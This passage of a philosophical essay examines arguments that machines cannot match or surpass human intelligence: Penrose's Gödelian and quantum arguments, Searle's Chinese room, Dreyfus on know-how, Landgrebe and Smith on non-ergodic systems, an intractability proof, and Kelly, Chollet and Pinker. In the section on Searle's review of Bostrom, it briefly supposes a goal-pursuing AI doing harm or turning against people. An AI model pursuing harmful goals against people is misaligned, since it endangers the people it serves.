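*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which Penrose regarded as central. It avoids Putnam's objection because it does not require anyone to inspect a program and see that the program is sound. Penrose was surprised that only one of the nine reviewers, Chalmers, discussed this argument.

A mathematician supposes that a formal system F captures all her methods of proof. She trusts those methods, so if the supposition is true, F must be sound. She then considers F′, which is F together with the statement that F captures all her methods of proof. If that statement is true, F′ is also sound, so its Gödel sentence is true. F′ cannot prove that sentence, but she has just derived it using her own methods and the supposition, all of which F′ would contain. The supposition must therefore be false, and the same reasoning works for any other F.

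Chalmers thought that this argument was free of the obvious flaws in the earlier ones, and he admitted that no knockdown refutation presented itself. He eventually located the flaw in the assumption that the mathematician knows her own reasoning to be sound. With help from the critic Daryl McCullough, he showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself. Write *B(X)* for "she believes *X*", and construct a sentence *H* such that

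$$H \leftrightarrow \neg B(H)$$

so that *H* means "she does not believe *H*". If she believed *H*, it would be false, and she would have a false belief. She is certain that she has none, so she concludes that she does not believe *H*. But that is what *H* means, so she now believes it, and it is false.

This derivation does not assume that she is a program. Any reasoner who is certain of his own soundness and can follow the steps reaches the same contradiction, so it would be a mistake to blame the contradiction in Penrose's argument on the supposition that the mind is a formal system. *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Sarma, 2006) quotes a passage in which McCullough draws a similar conclusion. He wrote that the limit is on our ability to reason about our own reasoning, and that it does not put computers at a disadvantage to people.

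Penrose replied that Chalmers's contradiction arises only when a reasoner may judge every kind of statement. He restricts his own argument to statements that a particular computation never halts. A reasoner who asserts only statements of this kind can trust himself without contradiction, because *H* is not one of them. This reply may not save the second argument, however, because the mathematician in that argument must also trust conclusions of the form "if I am F, then this computation never halts", which don't seem to belong to the restricted kind.

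Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, which Feferman quotes, he said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are problems about whole-number equations that are absolutely unsolvable. So if the mind is a machine, there may be mathematical truths that no person can prove. Many mathematicians would find that disappointing, but it is not absurd. Feferman considers a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he writes that Penrose's Gödelian argument does nothing to strengthen his conviction.

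### Penrose's step into physics

Putnam writes that Lucas seems to have thought his argument made the mind mysterious and largely separate from the physics and chemistry of the brain. Penrose, by contrast, holds in *Emperor's new mind* that mental states depend on "those same physical laws that govern inanimate objects". If mathematicians do something that no computer can do, and their brains are physical, then some physical process must be non-computable and the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is false.

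The known laws of physics do not obviously contain such a process, so Penrose looked for one in a gap in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, or combination, of several states, as when a particle is in two places at once. While nothing disturbs the system, the superposition changes smoothly according to an equation that a computer can solve to any desired accuracy. But a measurement yields only one of the possible results, apparently at random. Physicists disagree about how this "collapse" of the quantum state happens, or whether it really happens.

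Penrose proposes that collapse is a real process caused by gravity. A superposition of two different arrangements of mass becomes unstable and collapses by itself after a time of about

$$\tau \approx \frac{\hbar}{E_G}$$

where *ħ* is again a constant of nature and *E<sub>G</sub>* measures the gravitational difference between the two arrangements. The more mass a superposition displaces, the sooner it collapses. Penrose further conjectures that the outcome is neither random nor computable. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that the brain exploits such collapses in microtubules, tiny tubes of protein that help to give cells their structure.

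The formula gives only a time. The proposal's claim that the outcome is non-computable does not follow from it and is a separate guess. Putnam notes that Penrose admits he cannot say how all this might lead to a description of a possible brain that carries out non-computational processes.

A superposition might also not last long enough in the brain. When a superposition interacts with its surroundings, it loses the properties that distinguish it from an ordinary mixture of possibilities, a process physicists call decoherence. In *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), Max Tegmark calculated that this would take between about 10<sup>-13</sup> and 10<sup>-20</sup> seconds in a warm, wet brain. The processes that neuroscientists associate with thought take between about a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer.

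Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in *Quantum computation in brain microtubules* (2002) that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs. In their model the superposed states lie much closer together. After correcting for this and other differences, they calculated decoherence times of 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-4</sup> seconds, far longer than Tegmark's. But Hameroff and Penrose had linked conscious moments to brain rhythms of about 40 cycles per second, which would require superpositions to last about 25 milliseconds, at least 250 times as long as the corrected times. To close the gap, Hagan and his co-authors suggested that ordered water and a surrounding gel might shield the microtubules.

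Experiments have since tested separate parts of the proposal. If gravity makes quantum states collapse in the way the physicist Lajos Diósi described, charged particles should give off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, and their results ruled out the simplest version of Diósi's model (*Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, 2021). Penrose never specified in detail how the collapse happens, so the experiment does not rule out every version of his idea.

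Sana Khan and colleagues (2024) tested the biological side by giving rats a drug that binds to microtubules. The rats took about a minute longer, on average, to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This is some evidence that microtubules play a part in anaesthesia, but the effect need not involve quantum mechanics.

Even finding long-lived superpositions in neurons would not be enough to confirm Penrose's view. A brain that used only known quantum effects would still be computable, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one. His view requires a physical process whose results no program could reproduce, and none of these experiments tests for one. The main reason to expect such a process is still the argument from Gödel's theorem.

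### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle made an objection that does not depend on Gödel or on unknown physics. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room. People outside pass him questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes in a rulebook written in English, copies out the characters it gives as a reply, and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word of the conversation.

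Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, because it manipulates symbols according to their shape and has no access to their meaning. In the words of the blog New Savanna (2017), computers do "all syntax, but not a hint of semantics". Searle concluded that running a program, however good, is never enough for understanding. He regarded the brain as a kind of machine, and he allowed that an artificial machine might also think if it had the brain's causal powers, but not merely because it ran the right program.

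The most common answer is the systems reply. According to this reply, the man is only one component, like a single processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle's critics deny that this settles the matter, because one head might contain two sets of abilities that have little contact with each other. If someone asked the man in English about his childhood, he would draw on his own memories, but if they asked in Chinese, the rules would produce an answer unrelated to his life. His sincere report that he understands no Chinese may therefore be evidence only about the English speaker.

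According to the robot reply, a computer's symbols might come to mean something if it had a body with cameras and limbs that connected them to things in the world. Searle responded that a camera would only give the man in the room more symbols. The man could receive characters from a camera and send out others that moved a robot's arm without knowing that he was doing either.

Other critics imagined a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied by picturing the man operating a network of water pipes with valves that matched the speaker's neurons, and denied that the man or the pipes would understand anything. He also pointed out that a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet. But a computer that simulates a calculator really does add. The dispute is about whether understanding is more like rain or addition, and the Chinese room thought experiment alone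 doesn't settle it.

The story may also lead us to picture the wrong thing. A rulebook that could sustain any conversation in Chinese would be immense, and a man working by hand might need longer than a lifetime to answer one question. When people judge that nothing in the room understands, they may be imagining a clerk with a phrasebook. Searle could fairly answer that size and speed don't turn symbols into meanings, but at that point both sides are relying on intuition.

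### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

In October 2014 Searle applied his argument to superintelligence in The New York Review of Books, where he reviewed Bostrom's book and one by Luciano Floridi. His article, "What Your Computer Can't Know", relies on a distinction between things that exist whatever anybody thinks and things that exist only relative to an observer. Human consciousness belongs to the first group. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* summarises his example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and outputs 4. Searle argues that the output means nothing until a person interprets it, so the computer does not really compute anything on its own.

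Searle concluded that superintelligent computers would have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*). In his view, they could not rise up against people because they would not want anything. Levine reports in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that Searle saw a danger only in people misusing computers, as they can any other tool.

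The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, credited Searle with identifying real ambiguities in our concepts of mind. But MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) objects that his review scarcely engages with Bostrom's ideas. The objection seems fair on intelligence, because Bostrom defines superintelligence by cognitive performance. Searle may be right that such a machine would not be conscious, and he may prefer to reserve the word "intelligence" for conscious beings, but giving the machine another name would not show that it could not exist.

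Searle concedes in his review most of what a defender of superintelligence needs. He accepts that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that nobody need care whether a computer that flies aircraft or wins at chess is conscious. He thinks consciousness matters when the worry is about malice, because malice requires real motives. But a program that pursues a harmful goal without wanting anything can still do harm, and its effects, like those of a computer flying an aircraft, do not depend on whether anyone interprets its calculations.

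### Limits on ability and limits on understanding

Chalmers separates three questions that people often conflate when arguing about minds and machines: what it takes to simulate a person's physical behaviour, to produce conscious experience, and to explain that experience. Lucas and Penrose address the first question, and Searle addresses the second. Only an answer to the first could show a limit on what machines can do.

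If Lucas's argument were sound, every machine would fail to produce at least one arithmetical truth that a mind could see. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that no machine could then have the same cognitive abilities as humans. But Lucas called the question the machine cannot answer "niggling" and allowed that a machine might outdo people in nearly all respects. A machine that outdid people at everything except recognising its own Gödel sentence would satisfy Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which allows exceptions.

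Lucas accepted that people might one day build something so complex that it had a mind of its own and could answer the Gödel question correctly, but he would not have called it a machine. His conclusion therefore restricts what we may call such a thing more than it restricts what engineers can build.

Penrose's argument would have larger consequences. He thinks that non-computable understanding is central to human thought. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, John McCarthy (1995) summarises his view as the claim that nobody can build an artificial mind without new physics. If Penrose is right, the complete-science claim and the known-method claim are both false. The possibility claim could still be true, because a future machine could use the same physical process as the brain.

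Even then, it is less clear how far ordinary computers would fall short. Feferman reports that logicians can formalise most everyday mathematics, and apparently all the mathematics that science uses, in relatively weak formal systems. A program could in principle find any proof in such a system by searching through all possible proofs. The search might take far too long, but that is a problem of speed and method, unrelated to Gödel's theorem. AI's recent successes in mathematics do not refute Penrose, because a program can in principle prove any theorem that follows from standard axioms.

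If Searle is right, a program never understands anything merely by running. This would matter for whether AI systems have experiences or deserve moral consideration, but it would not limit their performance. Searle stipulates that the Chinese room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so he cannot also argue that a lack of understanding would make them worse. The same reasoning applies to a room that gave better answers than any human expert.

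Writers still use Searle's Chinese room to argue for a limit on ability. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, draws on Searle and the Gödelian argument to claim that AGI cannot emerge from present neural networks, however large they become. Bui describes such networks as insufficient for "genuine understanding". That would limit what they can do only if some tasks require genuine understanding, and Searle's thought experiment assumes that conversation in Chinese does not.

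## Arguments that human behaviour is too complex to model or learn

Some critics of AI argue that human behaviour is too varied, and depends too much on circumstances, to capture in a program, whether by writing rules or by training a machine on examples. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the earliest well-known version of this argument in the 1960s, when he taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

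### Dreyfus on rules and know-how

Most AI researchers at that time worked with explicit symbols. They tried to write down what a person knows as facts and rules, so that a program could reason from them. In *Alchemy and AI* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus attributed four assumptions to the field:

- The biological assumption: the brain processes information in separate steps, using some equivalent of on/off switches.
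- The psychological assumption: the mind works on pieces of information according to formal rules.
- The epistemological assumption: it is possible to put all knowledge into formal terms.
- The ontological assumption: the world consists of independent facts, which independent symbols can represent.

Dreyfus thought that anyone who expected AI to succeed had to accept at least one of these assumptions. He complained that researchers treated them as axioms, when each was a hypothesis that their work might not confirm.

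The biological assumption came from the discovery that neurons fire in all-or-nothing pulses. Dreyfus cited research suggesting that the timing of the pulses varies continuously, and by the early 1970s few people still held the assumption. Against the psychological assumption, he argued that people interpret everything against a background of common sense that they are mostly unaware of. Even someone who reasons with explicit symbols relies on this background to give them meaning, and Dreyfus did not believe that the brain stores the background as more symbols.

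The epistemological assumption could be true even if the mind does not follow rules. John McCarthy held that a machine could represent all knowledge in symbols, however people store it. Dreyfus saw no reason to believe this, because so much of what people know seems impossible to express formally. He also doubted the ontological assumption. If the facts that matter in a situation depend on one another and on what someone is trying to do, a programmer cannot supply them one at a time.

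In *Mind over Machine* (1986), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, Dreyfus distinguished "knowing-that" from "knowing-how". Knowing-that is the deliberate, step-by-step reasoning people use for difficult problems. Knowing-how is what they use to recognise a face, drive to work or find the right thing to say. A learner may start with rules about when to change gear, but an experienced driver responds to the situation without considering alternatives. Dreyfus thought that this skill depends on having a body, goals and a culture, and that nobody could turn it into rules.

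Turing had answered part of this argument in 1950. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", from laws of nature that apply to a person's body. People may follow no complete set of rules of conduct and still obey natural laws in everything they do. A computer could then simulate a driver's brain without containing any rules about driving. So Dreyfus may be right that experts do not consult rules, and the possibility claim may still be true.

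Dreyfus's criticism is much more damaging to the method of writing the rules down, and AI researchers have since largely moved to machine learning. Nobody writes rules about noses and eyes for a neural network that recognises faces. Its know-how, if that is the right word, is in millions of weights that no one could translate into instructions. In 2007 Dreyfus said he figured he had won, because the researchers had given up. But the networks that replaced the old programs also run on ordinary computers. They recognise faces well, and LLMs usually respond appropriately, so computers can have at least some know-how that nobody can put into words.

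Dreyfus's argument about the body is harder to assess. *Shared worlds, shared minds*, a 2025 article on embedding AI in physical and social surroundings, contrasts living organisms, which learn by acting, with current generative AI, which learns passively. An animal typically acts before each sensation, for example by moving its eyes, so it is always learning what its own movements do. This difference is real, but it does not show that a passive learner must end up less capable. Text and video record much of what people have learned by acting. Dreyfus's argument seems strongest for skills that these barely record, such as how hard to grip a wet glass, but a robot with sensors in its fingers could collect its own data about those.

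### New uses for old things

Dreyfus wrote about human skill, but *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) argues that all organisms, probably even bacteria to a limited extent, can find new "affordances", and that no algorithm can. "Affordances" is the psychologist James Gibson's word for what a creature's surroundings offer it, good or bad. A step affords climbing, for example. People find new affordances whenever they improvise, such as when they stop a ceiling leak with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape.

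One of their examples is an engine block, the heavy metal casting that holds a car engine's cylinders. It is made to help drive a car, but people could also use it as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a wine rack with bottles in the cylinders, or crack a coconut on one of its corners. Nobody can list all such uses in advance, because they depend on what people want and can do, which keeps changing. Nobody can deduce one use from another either. Someone who knows that the block makes a good paperweight knows that it is heavy, but not that its corners can crack a coconut.

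Suppose that a planning program has to open the coconut. It starts with a description of the available objects, their properties and the possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Roli and colleagues accept that it would find the answer if its description included that the block has rigid, sharp corners, that hitting a breakable object against such a corner can break it, and that coconuts are breakable. If the description left out the corners, the program could not discover them by searching. They conclude that an algorithm can only recombine what its description of the world already contains, and that true AGI is therefore not achievable while AI relies on algorithms.

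Jaeger (2023) later stated the conclusion more cautiously, calling true AGI extremely unlikely within the current algorithmic framework. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, which he co-wrote in 2024, describes organisms as living in a "large world" of ill-defined problems, and algorithms as confined to a "small world" where every problem is well defined.

The example shows that a list of uses would not be enough, but the planner that succeeds does not have one. It has some general knowledge about shapes and breaking, which would also lead it to many uses that its programmers never considered. The argument therefore depends on whether a machine's basic vocabulary must always be too poor to describe what it needs. People use a fixed alphabet to describe inventions that nobody had imagined when it was devised, and a camera's pixels can show an object of any shape, including its corners. A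 machine that learns from text or images starts with elements as general as these, and nobody has to tell it beforehand which features of an engine block will matter.

Robotics researchers already treat affordances as something for a machine to learn. In *What can I do here?* (2020), agents learn from data which actions will achieve an intended result, but the set of possible states and actions is given to them, which is the restriction that Roli and colleagues object to. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) describes a less restricted approach, in which a robot receives only raw sensor readings and must work out what the objects are and what its actions would do to them. The article lists this step among the field's open challenges.

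Another approach is to use LLMs. *Proposition of Affordance-Driven Environment Recognition Framework Using Symbol Networks* (2025) claims that its LLM-based method produced affordances close to those that people recognise. For example, the method is meant to produce "buy an apple" when an agent sees an apple in a shop. That use is familiar. It would be harder to test whether an LLM can find a new one, because people have written about so many odd uses for ordinary objects that its training data may already contain the answer.

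Roli and colleagues' deeper reason for thinking that algorithms cannot improvise is that nothing matters to an algorithm. An organism has to keep itself alive, so things can be good or bad for it, and this gives it a point of view from which some features of the world are relevant and others are not. They also argue that an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs and not on its own history. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that an LLM's weights and the text of the current conversation are both records of its history.

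The commenter seems to be right about history, but an LLM may still want nothing. That wouldn't necessarily limit its abilities. A person who wants a coconut opened can supply the goal, and the machine's suggestion is no worse because the machine doesn't share it. Roli and colleagues count the ability to choose one's own goals as part of general intelligence. If they are right about wanting, machines would lack that ability, but they might still outperform people at almost any task people gave them.

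### Landgrebe and Smith on non-ergodic processes

Landgrebe and Smith make the most mathematical version of the argument from complexity. Its main steps are:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
2. Complex systems behave in a non-ergodic way.
3. A machine can learn reliably from past data only if future data resemble them.
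4. Data from a non-ergodic process do not meet this condition, and nobody can write down the equations of such a process either, so nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence.
5. A computer can only run models, so no computer can have general intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. In a complex system, the parts affect one another, energy flows in and out, behaviour depends on context, and the range of possible states keeps changing. They give conversation as one example, because the speakers' intentions shift as they talk.

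A process is ergodic if one long history of it is representative of all its possible histories. For a quantity *X* that changes over time, this means that

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

The left side is the average of *X* along a single history over a very long time *T*. The right side, *E[X]*, is the average over all possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls it a million times will get about the same average as a million people who each roll it once. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ, or the average along a single history never converges.

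Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the difference with a gamble that they take from Ole Peters, who has written about ergodicity in economics. A player repeatedly stakes all her wealth on the toss of a coin. Heads multiplies it by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1.5+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.6=1.05$$

so wealth, averaged over all possible players, grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player gets about as many heads as tails. One of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which over two rounds amounts to a multiplier of

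$$\sqrt{0.9}\approx 0.949$$

per round, a loss of about 5 per cent. If she starts with £100 and gets 50 heads and 50 tails, she will finish with 52 pence. The average over all possible outcomes after 100 rounds is about £13,150, because a few players get extraordinarily lucky. About 86 per cent of players lose money.

A player who looked only at the average would badly misjudge her own likely result. But a machine could easily learn this process. The coin behaves the same way in every round, so a program given data from a few hundred tosses could estimate both multipliers and their odds, and then calculate that most players lose. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they say nobody can model as if they had recurrent patterns. Non-ergodicity is therefore not enough to make a process unlearnable. Landgrebe and Smith also need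 to show that human behaviour lacks patterns stable enough to learn, which is difficult to believe because people follow grammar, form habits and keep working hours.

Their case against machine learning concerns how a program generalises from examples. During training, the program adjusts a model *f* to reduce its average error on *n* examples:

$$\hat{R}_n(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

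Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is an input, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the desired output, and *ℓ* measures how far the model's answer is from it. Statistical theory gives developers reason to expect a similar error on new cases if those cases come from the same probability distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up as often as they did in training. If the distribution has changed, a small error in training does not guarantee a small error on new cases. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's messages may miss spam that uses new tricks. Landgrebe and Smith claim that human intelligence and its environment always change in this way, so no sample of past behaviour can be adequate.

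Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee disappears, but a model can still work without one. The spam filter may keep catching most spam, and its developers can retrain it on the new tricks. How well a model copes depends on how much has changed and on whether it has learned something that remains true. Their formal condition requires only that the old and new distributions differ, so a tiny change would satisfy it as well as a complete one.

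Defenders of neural networks sometimes answer with the universal approximation theorems. George Cybenko, and Kurt Hornik with two colleagues, proved in 1989 that a large enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They add that the theorems assume a fixed function and a fixed range of inputs, whereas the real world is open and keeps changing. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorems prove that training will produce AGI, but it does not show that training will fail.

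In the first edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it was impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole, a passage that Rapaport quotes. The book came out in August 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. LLMs still make mistakes that no attentive person would make, so Landgrebe and Smith could defend their claim by stressing the words "any" and "as a whole". But a network trained on an incomplete sample of human language can plainly hold a conversation on most subjects, which their argument gave little reason to expect.

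### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport argues that the first edition shows only a practical impossibility, and he distinguishes two senses of "cannot". The Epistemic Cannot, as he calls it, means that mathematicians currently know no method for modelling complex systems, while the Logical Cannot means that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith need to establish the Logical Cannot, and they compare their claim to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. That proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book, which mostly describes what existing methods cannot do.

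Landgrebe and Smith consider the possibility of new mathematics, but say it would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that leading scientists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, have ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He argues that people who lived before calculus could not have imagined it, yet their descendants invented it. He also notes that the complex systems textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite describes such systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the view that nobody will ever understand them.

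Rapaport also rejects Landgrebe and Smith's premise that engineers could build a human-level machine only by emulating the human brain in software. Human intelligence covers a wide range, he says, and a machine needs only to fall within it, by whatever method. He compares them to someone who argues that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough. They also want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. No human driver meets that standard, and Rapaport thinks it more sensible to ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

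Landgrebe and Smith argue that an approximate model would not be enough because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". Small errors in a long-range weather forecast do grow in roughly this way, but an agent seldom needs a long-range forecast of everything around it. A driver keeps watching the road and correcting her steering, so her errors have little time to grow, and a machine with cameras can do the same.

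### Whether the argument would rule out human learning

People also have only the past to learn from, and their future always differs from it, so their experience is a sample from a distribution that has changed. Yet someone who learned to drive in one town can easily drive in another. Either past experience is a better guide than Landgrebe and Smith allow, or the brain copes in some way that does not depend on it.

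Landgrebe and Smith appear to choose the second answer, since they define intelligence as coping with non-ergodic processes without preparation. But people prepare for a very long time. Children spend years learning to speak and to get along with others, and evolution shaped nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years before that. An adult who deals well with a new situation usually draws on much of what she learned in earlier ones. Landgrebe and Smith also complain that a machine might give a routine answer to an urgent cry for help, but Rapaport points out that a person under pressure might fail in an emergency too.

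Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a brain can act without a mathematical model, whereas a computer can do nothing without one. They maintain that intelligent behaviour needs the whole complex system, citing drugs and diseases that impair thought by disrupting part of the brain. This shows that a human brain needs its parts. An aircraft also needs its wings, but it does not follow that only an exact copy of that aircraft could fly. As materialists, Landgrebe and Smith accept that some physical process turns a person's limited experience into sensible behaviour in a changing world, but they have not identified any feature of this process that an artificial system could never share.

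In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on sequences of tokens (the pieces of text that an LLM processes) that are absent from their training material. Read literally, the prediction is already false, because almost any long question contains a sequence that nobody has written before, and LLMs answer many such questions correctly. They presumably mean situations of a new kind. A new mathematical proof might not count, since their argument is about systems that lack the strict rules of mathematics. New tests of practical judgement in unfamiliar situations would be fairer. Landgrebe and Smith criticise existing benchmarks at length, but concede that failures on these tests do not prove their impossibility thesis.

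### The intractability theorem

Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof comparable to the impossibility results of computer science. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating a system with human-like cognition is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow impossibly fast as the problem gets larger. They accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, and they think this idea is useful for building theories of the mind, but they reject the inference that engineers can therefore soon build it.

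The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw examples from a distribution *D* of pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. From these she must find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the requirement as

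$$\Pr_{s\sim D_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

The left side is the probability that the program's response to a situation *s* belongs to *B<sub>s</sub>*, the set of human-like responses to that situation. The fraction is the probability that a behaviour picked at random from *B*, the set of all possible behaviours, belongs to *B<sub>s</sub>*. The size of the situation's description is *n*, and *ε(n)* is the margin by which the program must beat chance. This margin may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Dr Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, so if this task is intractable, building a convincing imitation of a person should be harder still.

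Van Rooij and colleagues call the task AI-by-Learning. To show that it is intractable, they connect it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. The problem starts with a source of strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label that is also 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

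1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. She could apply it to examples from the source of labelled strings.
3. She could test the program it produced on new examples from the same source.
4. If the program beat chance, she would know that a perfect program existed. If repeated attempts failed, she could conclude that none did.
5. She would then have a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

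This strategy is standard in computer science. Such results also usually assume that certain hard problems have no fast solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, finds the error in the proof's step from human behaviour to labelled strings. The hypothetical method learns from examples of what people do. The proof applies it to examples generated by any efficient program, and a method that works for human behaviour might fail on those. If the definition of AI-by-Learning requires the method to work for every such program, the proof can be valid. But then it is about learning almost anything, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions cannot be learned from examples.

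Guerzhoy's objection is that the mathematics in the proof is not specific to people. Anyone could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, and conclude that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do this in 2012. A defender could answer that success on one collection does not strictly refute a claim of intractability, which is about how difficulty grows with size. Guerzhoy also has a simpler example that avoids this answer. The same proof would apply to learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which is obviously easy at any size.

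Human behaviour follows patterns. Chess players make legal moves, and people writing in English mostly follow its grammar. A cryptographic function, by contrast, produces outputs that a computer can generate quickly but nobody can predict without knowing how the function works. The theorem covers sources like this. Van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that everyday behaviour is as hard to learn as such a source, and Guerzhoy says that they have not. Even if a class of problems is proven intractable in general, a particular problem in that class may be easy.

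Critics might point to human behaviour that is hard to learn, such as carrying out a complicated algorithm to encode messages with a secret key. Guerzhoy accepts that no machine could learn to predict those messages if the training data left out the key. But another person could not predict them either, so a machine's failure would not make it less capable than a human. It is also unclear whether people can follow arbitrary algorithms in their heads, since their working memory is small. When they use pen and paper, the training data could include the intermediate steps, which may make learning easier.

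Any successful proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns to others. A convolutional neural network, for example, checks every part of an image for the same local features, which helps it learn from photographs but would help little with random strings. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website reporting on a talk by van Rooij, the theorem shows that learning a model of human cognition is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Developers make such assumptions whenever they design a network.

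The public version of the claim goes further than the theorem. The Dutch trade magazine Computable wrote that there would never be enough computing power to create human-level AGI through machine learning. Even if its assumptions hold, a theorem about how the required computing power grows does not by itself establish how much is needed for conversations and tasks of ordinary length.

Children are born with inductive biases that let them learn to behave like the people around them, from far less language than developers use to train an LLM. Anyone who claims to prove that no efficient learner could do this would have to explain how children do it. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that machines can learn human-like behaviour efficiently, and perhaps nobody will ever find the right inductive biases for them.

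## Whether anything can be smarter than humans across the board

Every learning method favours some patterns over others, so it does well only where those patterns occur. Some critics conclude that every intelligence is specialised, and that "smarter than humans" therefore has no clear meaning. If they are right, nobody can define a superintelligence or build one.

### Kelly, Chollet and Pinker on specialised minds

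Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published an essay there in 2017 called "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". He listed five assumptions that he thought people must make if they expect superintelligence soon:

1. AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate.
2. We will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like our own.
3. We can make human intelligence in silicon.
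4. Intelligence can expand without limit.
5. A superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

Kelly found no evidence for any of them. Some of his doubts are practical. For example, he expects cost to seriously limit attempts to imitate human thought in silicon. But he also claims that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is far better than any mathematician at long division. Kelly thinks we should picture a large space containing many kinds of mind, each good at different things, instead of a ladder with mice near the bottom, people higher up and machines about to climb past them.

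François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a similar argument in "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", also published in 2017. He wrote that human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long, because it would lack the reflexes and instincts for using eight arms and living under water. He added that a brain achieves little without the right upbringing, and that most of what people can do depends on language, books, tools and other people.

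In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker objected to the idea of intelligence as "a boundless continuum of potency". He regards a mind as a set of mechanisms, each of which solves only some problems. The mechanism that recognises faces, for example, does not help with algebra. On this view, intelligence has no single ingredient that engineers could simply add more of.

The idea of a ladder of intelligence may come partly from IQ tests. In *pinker on alignment and intelligence*, Hanania suggested to Pinker that long arguments over *g*, the common factor in people's test scores, had led people to see intelligence as a single scale covering every species.

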